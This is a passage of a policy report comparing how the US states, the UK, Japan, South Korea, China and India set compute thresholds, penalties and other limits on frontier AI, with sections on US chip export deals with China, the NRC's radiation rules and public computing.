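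Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the law covers. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that in practice the state laws would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. But the data are mostly estimates, because companies seldom publish the real figures. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have usually been too high.

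Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten notable models would exceed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The count in May 2026 was three, well behind that pace, though it leaves out models whose computation Epoch AI could not estimate. If the forecast is roughly right, the law will cover hundreds of models by 2030 and may still miss some of the most capable ones. The revenue threshold will spare small companies most of the work of complying, but it won't extend the law to the models that the computation threshold misses.

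The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* could have addressed this by letting a state agency set a new compute threshold from January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure. Early versions of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed that power along with the audits. Under the final law, California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

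Lawmakers acknowledged in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that this might require another law. Bommasani and colleagues had advised them to make sure that somebody could update the numbers in the threshold and even replace the measure it used. Giving up a quick way to change the threshold may prove the most harmful concession in SB 53, although it attracted much less attention than the fines.

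### Defining a frontier model by what it can do

A law could instead cover any model that reaches a capability threshold, such as finding serious software flaws unaided. It would apply to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that had the dangerous ability, but not to one trained with 10^27 FLOP that lacked it. Better training methods would no longer exempt a model by reducing the compute it needs. This would also have addressed Newsom's 2024 complaint that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

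A developer can forecast computation before training begins, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. The developer might therefore discover only after months of work that its model was subject to the law. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the testing organisation METR. A company would have an incentive to test badly, since a weak test could keep its model outside the law. Independent testers would have to do the tests or check them, but California and New York removed that kind of requirement.

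Combining the two measures would probably work better than using either alone. A state could require a short set of tests for every model above a fairly low compute threshold, and apply the full duties to those that showed dangerous abilities. It could also let an agency designate a model that the threshold or tests missed, as the European Commission can.

Either version would bring back the economic argument. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP has been politically easy to keep because it spares nearly every startup and university. As training gets cheaper, a capability threshold low enough to catch dangerous models would eventually cover some small companies. Their supporters in Congress and state legislatures would then have a stronger case than Lofgren had in 2024 that the rules threatened new businesses.

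## What limits have the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, China and India set?

All five governments expect AI to bring economic growth. South Korea is the only one with a compute threshold in force. In January 2026 it adopted 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in American state law. Britain has put off a law on frontier models for more than two years, Japan has an AI law without penalties, India relies mostly on older laws, and China checks a chatbot's answers before the public can use it.

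### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with support from both main parties, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Legislators left the government to set the threshold for safety duties. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on the detailed rules, cites regulatory trends abroad and advances in AI as reasons for choosing 10^26. The ministry noted that California used 10^26 and the EU 10^25, so foreign practice can't have settled its choice of the looser figure. The second reason, advances in AI, resembles the technical case for raising the EU's threshold.

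The ministry was open about wanting growth. It called its approach "promoting rather than regulating", and the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the decree a cornerstone for making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. But a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have placed little burden on Korean developers, because the largest Korean models of early 2026 had used only a few times 10^24 FLOP, judging by their published size and training data. The decree's looser threshold mainly spared foreign companies, and perhaps future Korean ones. It did not satisfy everyone who wanted lighter rules. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, criticised compute thresholds as a blunt obligation.

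A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for incidents and send the results to the ministry. The Act does not say how much risk may remain. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the rules add risk-based criteria, so the Act does not cover every model above 10^26. Officials said in January 2026 that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met all the conditions. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes a separate set of duties for "high-impact" systems of any size in areas such as health care and hiring. A system can fall under both sets.

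South Korea's fines are small. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the maximum at 30 million won (about $20,000) per violation, which is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that earns 1 trillion won. California's maximum fine would take a far larger share from a company at the revenue threshold in California's law. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a local representative and disobeying a corrective order among the offences. A developer that neglected its safety duties would apparently be fined only if it then ignored an order to comply.

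Nobody is likely to pay even that fine before 22 January 2027, because the ministry promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. AlgeriaTech stresses that the ministry can still inspect companies and suspend dangerous services, while the US government's International Trade Administration reports that investigations as well as fines will wait, except in exceptional cases. Both can be right, since the ministry has kept its powers but plans to use them rarely. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents describing the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

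The delay in fines had a practical reason. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry was still finalising the decree four weeks before the Act took effect, so companies had little time to prepare. The ministry also rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a similar year without fines. But preparation time does not explain a permanent maximum fine of $20,000. *Doing Business In... 2026* (Chambers, 2026) reports that the ministry put industrial growth ahead of punishing companies, which explains the weak enforcement better than it explains the choice of threshold.

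### Japan

Japan's ruling party once considered a stricter law than Korea's. In February 2024 a Liberal Democratic Party team outlined a bill that would have let the government designate developers of powerful models, require them to test for dangers, and punish those that refused. The law that parliament passed in May 2025, usually called the AI Promotion Act, has no designation power, testing requirement, compute or capability threshold, or penalties.

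The Act requires companies to cooperate with the government's AI policies. If AI violates people's rights, officials can investigate, offer guidance and publish information, so a company that ignores them mainly risks its reputation. Older laws, such as those on privacy and crime, still apply and carry penalties. In January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women, the Cabinet Office asked Grok's owner to improve the safeguards. The company restricted the feature that month, but other countries were blocking Grok or threatening fines, so the case is weak evidence of how well a request works alone.

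The government said that Japan lagged in developing and using AI, and that many of its people were anxious about AI. In a government survey published in 2025, 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. Ministers wanted a law that would increase AI use in Japan, and thought existing laws and voluntary guidelines could handle the risks. The goal of the cabinet's first plan under the Act, from December 2025, is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

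Of the five governments, Japan's most directly linked its lack of penalties to economic growth. But the 2024 outline was never a government bill, and Japanese ministries have long preferred guidance to fines in other industries too. Few Japanese companies train models near the frontier, so penalties would have fallen mostly on American developers, whom Japanese officials would have struggled to inspect.

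### The United Kingdom

The British government promised a binding law on AI but has not produced one. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, Keir Starmer's new government undertook to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful" AI models (Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the different approach of earlier Conservative governments, whose "pro-innovation" policy left AI to existing regulators. In 2022 ministers asked those regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns instead of "hypothetical or low risks". That instruction could exclude the worst dangers, such as a biological attack using AI, which was hypothetical then and still is.

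In early 2025 ministers delayed the AI bill while seeking good relations with the new Trump administration, and later discussed a broader one. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill. Bacudo (2026), in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*, reports that this bill would give departments new powers to revise or repeal rules they consider outdated or burdensome.

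Britain has no compute or capability threshold and does not require frontier models to be tested before release. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests many leading models, but only with the developers' permission. Other laws apply to how people use AI, and some carry heavy penalties. The Online Safety Act, for instance, allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

The Deregulation Act 2015 also requires dozens of British regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". The duty took effect in 2017, and in 2024 the government extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators. Official guidance says regulators should not pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections, but companies can still cite the duty when a regulator is deciding how strictly to act. The duty has had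 no direct effect on frontier models so far, because no regulator is responsible for them. If Parliament created one, ministers would have to decide whether the duty applied to it.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, recommended that every regulator report each year on how it had enabled growth from AI. It also suggested that, if regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" to license trials of AI products that sector rules would otherwise prevent. Official documents rarely link growth to risk tolerance so openly. But Clifford meant products such as medical software, not models that might cause a catastrophe, and he also recommended continued support for the government's AI safety testers. Ministers have not created the body.

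In October 2026 the UK government took a step towards binding control by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and power companies. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment to mean that a developer could be covered if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. The details depend on later regulations and a consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so the amendment itself sets no limit on any model.

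The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced a week earlier that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This remains a request in Britain, and each developer decides what "adequately" means. California's legislature once tried to make a similar instruction binding.

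On 6 December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a general law on frontier AI. He argued in an interview that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed compulsory independent testing before release because Britain might lose access to the best models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials also feared losing the AI Security Institute's early access to American systems. This economic argument differs from the one in California. Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters but depends on models that foreign companies own, and Reynolds worried more about customers losing access to models than about Britain losing an industry.

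Some evidence supports his fear. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. If the AI Act caused the whole difference between the UK and the EU, it affected 4% of releases. The true effect could be smaller, because the EU also has strict privacy and competition rules. But Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, and a company that would accept a burdensome rule to reach 450 million people in the EU might not accept it to reach 70 million in Britain.

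Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had just used growth to argue for stricter rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which warned that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. The report identified ten gaps in British law. The first was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or any risk threshold, and the committee wanted the government to choose one and defend its choice before Parliament. Another was the lack of power to stop a model's release. Reynolds and the committee both wanted Britain to use more AI, but they disagreed about whether rules would help or hinder this.

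### India

India briefly had a stricter policy on releasing models than Britain has now. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry told platforms to get explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the public. Startup founders and investors protested that this would cripple startups. Within days a minister said that startups were exempt, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the requirement for everyone. Nobody had produced new evidence that the models were safe, so economic objections probably contributed a lot to the reversal. But the order was also badly drafted, and lawyers doubted the ministry had the power to issue it.

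The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry published in November 2025, made the preference explicit by including "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles, although another is safety. The guidelines are not binding and contain no compute or capability threshold. They recommend a national database of AI incidents, more work by India's AI safety institute, and voluntary commitments by companies. The official reason for not proposing a general AI law was that existing laws, such as those on computer crime, personal data and consumer protection, already cover many of the harms, and that the government can fill gaps as they appear.

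Deepfakes were an exception. In February 2026, three months after the guidelines, the same ministry made labels compulsory for realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. It also required platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post, which could cost it far more than a fixed fine. The ministry made one concession, dropping an earlier proposal that labels cover at least 10% of an image. India was therefore willing to burden large technology companies when the harm was familiar and visible to voters.

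### China

China's goals for AI are at least as ambitious as those of the other four countries. Its "AI Plus" plan aims to put AI into most of the economy by 2030. But it also has the strictest controls of the five on what AI services may tell users. The government has built up these controls through a series of regulations and has postponed plans for a general AI law.

China's most important limits are its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. By the end of 2025, regulators had registered more than 700 services. Since September 2025, separate rules have required companies to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

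These duties apply to services that can influence public opinion, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model, so they can cover a small model while missing a larger one. A company does not need to register a model that it only uses internally or only offers abroad. For some risks, such as a model escaping during testing, the measures can therefore leave out the most dangerous stage.

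A national standard sets numerical pass marks for the assessment. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. These are the closest that any of the five countries has come to a numerical limit on a model's behaviour, but they are pass rates rather than probabilities of harm. A model that gave a dangerous answer to one question in 50 could pass, even if that answer could kill thousands of people. The standard does not explain why the figures are 90% and 95%. It is formally voluntary, but companies follow it because regulators rely on it when deciding which companies to register.

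The standard lists 31 types of risk, including content that threatens state power or national unity, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrets and privacy violations. The list does not include biological weapons or loss of human control. China addresses those risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in September 2025. The second version covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI could escape human control. It recommends safeguards and a way to grade risks, but companies do not have to follow it.

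Chinese regulators can suspend a service that breaks the binding rules, and since January 2026 the revised Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to stop prohibited content. A suspension would matter much more to a large company than the fine.

Concern for growth softened these controls before they took effect. The first draft of the interim measures, from April 2023, required training data and output to be true and accurate, and set its own fines. The final version required only effective steps to improve accuracy, replaced the fines with penalties in existing laws, and clearly exempted research and other uses not offered to the public. It also gave development and security equal weight. The internet regulator wrote the draft alone, but seven agencies, including the state's economic planners, issued the final version.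 Some of the softening was unavoidable, since no developer could have guaranteed that every answer was true. But the final version kept the duties to register and to control political content.

China has combined strong growth goals with binding controls, at least over speech that the government considers a threat to its power. Two conditions made this easier. The leading American chatbots are not officially available in China, so developers there had little foreign competition for domestic users and no comparable market to move to. The state could also check for prohibited content by reading a sample of answers, whereas a danger that has never occurred is much harder to assess. Neither condition would help a democratic government regulate catastrophic risk. China has also been slow to regulate that risk, even though its developers release many of their models for anyone to download.

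### Growth and strictness compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the official texts and rules above. "Strictness" covers only binding rules in force in late 2026, so it excludes the British cyber amendment and all voluntary frameworks.

| Country | Growth emphasis | Compute or capability threshold | Strictness on catastrophic risk | Strictness on other AI harms | Main penalty |
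|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | High: regulators must consider growth | None | Very low | Moderate, through general laws | None specific to AI; large fines under other laws |
| Japan | High: aims to be the easiest place to develop and use AI | None | Very low | Low, apart from general laws | None under the AI Promotion Act |
| South Korea | High: aims to be a top-three AI power | 10^26 FLOP, with added criteria | Low: duties apply, but fines are small and deferred | Moderate: labels and duties for high-impact systems | 30 million won |
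| China | High: targets for use across the economy | None; most public chatbots must register | Very low | High: assessment before launch, registration and labels | 10 million yuan, or suspension of the service |
| India | High: innovation ranks above restraint | None | Very low | Moderate: labels and removal within three hours | Loss of immunity for users' content |

The table shows no link between growth emphasis and overall strictness, but it could hardly show one because growth emphasis is high in every row. For the same reason, growth emphasis cannot explain why China assesses chatbots before launch and Japan does not. A finer score might not help, since Antoine and Chalmers placed China, India and Japan in the same cluster even though their rules have little in common.

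Except for South Korea, these governments have imposed binding rules on companies only for harms that citizens or officials can already see, such as deepfakes, fraud and forbidden speech. They have left catastrophic risk to voluntary tests and advice. Even South Korea has barely begun to enforce its rules. Promises of growth may be one reason, because limits on frontier models seem to threaten more of the expected gains than labels on videos do. But governments also don't know how to measure the chance that a model will help somebody kill thousands of people, whereas they can recognise a deepfake, so they might have made the same choice without any hope of growth.

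Five countries are too few to separate these explanations. Even if someone could rank all five by growth emphasis and by strictness, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly, or differ only by a swap of two consecutive places, about once in 24 tries (5 of the 120 possible orders). If reversed or nearly reversed orders also counted as a pattern, the chance would double to one in 12. Changing one doubtful rating could create or destroy the result.

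The countries also differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison. China has several companies near the frontier and a government that can order them to comply. Britain hosts a leading laboratory owned by an American company. Japan, South Korea and India mostly use frontier models trained by foreign companies, so a strict threshold would burden their own developers less but would also be harder for them to enforce. South Korea could adopt a compute threshold partly because no Korean model was close to it, much as Illinois could require audits without a leading developer in the state.

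Changes within a country are better evidence than differences between countries, because a country's legal system and industry stay roughly the same. China softened its draft measures in about three months, India withdrew its permission rule in two weeks, and Japan dropped the penalties that a ruling-party team had proposed a year earlier. Economic arguments accompanied all three changes. But India also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content to a twelfth of an earlier limit, while promising growth as emphatically as ever.

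## What happens to safety limits when the state invests in AI?

A government that only regulates AI has little of its own money at stake. Many governments now also pay for chips and data centres, offer land and electricity, or take a share of what AI companies earn. Using public resources, purchasing or ownership to build up an industry is called industrial policy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, counts regulation as another tool of industrial policy, because a government can also help an industry by choosing not to restrain it. Its collection of essays on several regions found that new industrial policies for AI often came with weak regulation.

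### Money as a motive and as leverage

Suppose a government owns 10% of an AI developer worth $500 billion, and a proposed testing rule would cut the company's value by 4%, or $20 billion. The treasury would lose $2 billion. A government without a stake would lose only some tax. The rule's benefit, a smaller chance of catastrophe, would not appear in either government's accounts. Subsidies can have a similar effect, because a minister who has funded a data centre will not welcome a rule that leaves it half empty.

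But public money also lets a government set conditions. Laboratories had to follow the American guidelines on recombinant DNA because the National Institutes of Health paid for their research. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, bars recipients from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. A government that owns an AI company can go further and tell it to delay a model, without needing a new law.

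A government that owns part of a company doesn't necessarily control it. When the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no seat on the board and gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants or share in the profits from them. The deal shows that a state can ask less of a company as a part-owner than it did as a funder, although the terms it dropped were not safety conditions.

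### Chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, mainly to slow the Chinese military and the AI developers that might help it. The main limit is on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Like a compute threshold for models, the TPP limit is a proxy for danger, and officials can change it.

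From 2023, US officials would by default refuse a licence to sell China a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The limit was 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area. Nvidia designed a slower chip for China, the H20, with a TPP just below 2,400, where another licence requirement began.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, citing national security. By August it had reversed the decision. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, as Fortune (2025) reported. Trump had first asked for 20%.

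The two senior members of the House committee on China, one from each party, objected. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Democrat, warned that the deal made security principles look "negotiable for the right fee", according to a second article in Fortune (2025). A White House spokesman told Semafor that the government could both raise revenue and protect national security. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that the precedent mattered more than the chips, which were unlikely to change much for China.

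Trump followed this precedent four months later, in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip in China in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP.

| Chip | TPP | American terms for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,400 | 15% of revenue, from August 2025 |
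| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 25% tariff and case-by-case licence, from January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | Same as the H200 |
| Nvidia B30A (a planned chip for China) | At least 27,000 | Refused in November 2025 |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, formally replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It gave the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP, so officials probably set it to fit products they had already decided to allow, instead of working out how much computing power China could safely have.

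Federal law forbids charging a fee for an export licence and the Constitution forbids taxing exports, so the government collects the 25% as an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how this works. The chips are made in Taiwan, but a new rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China, and the government charges the tariff when they enter the United States. The research service considers the legality of this debatable. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the tariff's official purpose as reducing dependence on foreign semiconductors. The tariff does little to achieve this, because it exempts chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses.

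Under the rule's safeguards, a company may send China no more than half as many of each chip as it has sold for use in the United States, it must not delay American orders, and its Chinese customers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. CNAS calculates in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the cap would still let China buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice China's expected production for the year. CNAS also considers the safeguards almost unenforceable, because a buyer could pass the chips on or rent them out, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the military.

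IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales could cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The rule caps sales, so its effect would be smaller, but the bureau can change the cap at any time.

Trump openly gave economic reasons for the policy, promising that it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The benefit to taxpayers was small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). 25% of that is $600 million, or about 0.05% of what the federal government collects in three months. Nvidia's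 own sales were probably the more persuasive argument, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months.

There were other reasons for the policy too. Trump announced it after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, so it may have been part of a wider bargain. Officials had also reportedly concluded that the Chinese company Huawei was catching up, which would make a ban less useful. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), disputed this in a letter to the commerce secretary, pointing out that Huawei's best system beat Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", treating Nvidia's revenue as a source of security.

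Even with these caveats, the H200 case is the best example in this section of a government raising a limit for economic reasons. The government attached a price to the higher limit, and the president described the gain in jobs and money. However, the promised gain was narrower than national growth, since most of it would go to one company.

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" of the chips compared with the number of licences, and that his bureau had refused some orders, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026). In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, puts the number of H200s waiting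 in Hong Kong for Chinese approval at around 600,000. That seems too high for $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to $4,000 a chip, unless Nvidia had booked most of the sales in other quarters or not at all. Whatever the true number, the Chinese government kept out chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell.

The January policy still appears to be in force, but Washington has tightened the rules on renting American chips in other countries, which Chinese companies could do to get around the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s. The rule also extends licence requirements to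 five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because chips sold there might end up in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy 10,000 H200s with a licence, while a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent 1,000 to the same company.

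### Radiation rules and electricity for data centres

Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and this has put pressure on radiation limits, which have nothing to do with AI models. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Atomic Energy Commission's successor as safety regulator, to license reactors faster and "adopt science-based radiation limits". The order was unusually blunt for an official document in criticising the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs" of the NRC's aversion to risk, and it named AI among the industries that nuclear power could supply.

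The NRC allows a nuclear worker to receive at most 50 millisieverts of radiation a year and a nuclear plant to expose a member of the public to at most 1. Below those limits, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA.

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop the rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) but keep the dose limits, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). Operators would instead follow a "graded approach", taking stricter precautions as a worker's expected dose approached the limit. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. In late August the NRC was still preparing to abandon it, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel,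 2026).

A rough calculation shows how much room the dose limits leave. Regulators commonly assume that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) carries a 5% chance of a fatal cancer. Workers at American nuclear plants who receive a measurable dose get about 1 millisievert a year on average. If 1,000 workers each receive that much, the expected number of eventual deaths from the year's exposure is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05

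At the legal limit of 50 millisieverts, it would be 2.5. Nobody expects doses to rise fiftyfold, and the NRC is relying on its other standards and on industry practice to prevent a large increase. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that the agency is lowering its standards and describes the change as "removing the ambiguity". He expects the change to make little difference to existing reactors but to help companies design and build small new ones faster.

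The calculation depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that half the dose does half the harm, down to zero. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, whose cancer rates clearly rose at doses above about 100 millisieverts. Below that, any extra cancers are hard to detect, since around four in ten people develop cancer anyway. Critics point out that cells repair some radiation damage, and that people in Kerala, a part of India with high natural radiation, do not clearly get more cancer. In 2005 the French Academy of Sciences argued that the model probably exaggerates the danger of low doses.

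The largest study of nuclear workers makes it harder to believe that any dose of radiation is completely safe. In 2023, David Richardson and colleagues published results for about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. The rate of death from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, a unit that for this kind of radiation is about the same as a sievert. For a worker with a career total of 20 millisieverts, the rate would be about 1% higher. The increase per unit of dose was no smaller at low doses, and may have been larger. Such studies can't rule out every other cause, such as smoking.

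The NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear model in 2021, but reopened the question in 2025 because of the president's order, which was issued largely for economic and geopolitical reasons. New science was probably not the cause, since the most important study published after the 2021 decision gave no reason to relax. ALARA is therefore a fairly good example of a government loosening a duty to serve an economic aim, though on the evidence up to August the change was only proposed. AI was one of several motives. The nuclear industry had complained about ALARA for decades, and the administration also wanted nuclear power for energy independence.

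The change might even be good. If cheaper reactors replaced coal plants, cleaner air could prevent more deaths than the extra radiation caused. A regulator could accept that argument without believing that low doses are harmless. It would then be making the trade openly, and it could say how much extra radiation it would allow.

### Public computing

In February 2025 the European Commission earmarked €20 billion of its InvestAI programme for AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which companies and governments would pay for together. Such a site could train a frontier model very quickly. If the chips were H200s running at 40% of their rated speed, the time needed to reach the AI Act's threshold would be

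10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 126,000 seconds

or about 35 hours. European taxpayers would be helping to pay for machines that could produce a model with presumed systemic risk in a day and a half.

The AI Act would apply to that model whoever owned the chips, even if the gigafactory set no safety terms of its own. Funding terms could still improve on what the Act does badly. The operator of a gigafactory could measure how much computation a customer used, instead of relying on the customer's declaration as the AI Office does. It could also require customers to run pre-release tests, which the Act generally exempts, in a secure environment, and cut off any customer that refused. EU research grants already require recipients to respect ethical principles, so attaching conditions like these to funding would not be new.

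Public computing programmes elsewhere have provided for safety in different ways. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the national supercomputers. This supports safety research but places no duty on other users. India's government approved a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with 44% for computing and 0.2% for "safe and trusted AI". In the Gulf, the conditions have come from the United States, which controls exports of the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. The US government's main worry was that the chips might reach China, but it could also have required tests for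 dangerous abilities as a condition of the sales.

Budgets and announcements like these show that governments have a financial interest in keeping data centres busy, but they don't show what each user's contract requires, so we can't tell from them how strict the programmes are. So far there is no good evidence that this interest has led a government to change a safety limit. The EU kept its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP while it was planning the gigafactories, and Britain and India had no such threshold to relax.

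Who else is investing may matter more than how much the state spends. The AI Now Institute notes that when Britain committed close to $1.5 billion to public computing, Microsoft pledged almost double that for its own data centres in the country. The institute concludes that public programmes tend to deepen governments' dependence on the large companies that supply the chips and cloud services. A minister who needs both Microsoft's data centres and the government's own will find it harder to impose conditions on either.

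## Does treating AI as a security matter narrow or broaden the risks that get priority?

The US government allowed more chip sales to China in January 2026 and forced two American AI models off the market in June. Officials defended both decisions as good for national security. Security framing treats AI mainly as a national security issue, with hostile states, criminals or rivals as the danger. It can apparently accompany either looser or tighter limits.

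The best-known theory of how such framing works is securitization, which the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that people would reject in ordinary politics. The audience may accept a threat that isn't real or reject one that is. The three scholars generally preferred to keep problems in ordinary politics, where people can argue about the downsides.

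*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that treating access to frontier models as a security question leaves most people with little say and draws attention away from basic protections such as proper login systems.

The theory leaves open whether security framing makes a government more careful about AI. That depends on which harms officials count, whose safety they protect, and what they can do once they have declared something a danger.

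### Which harms count

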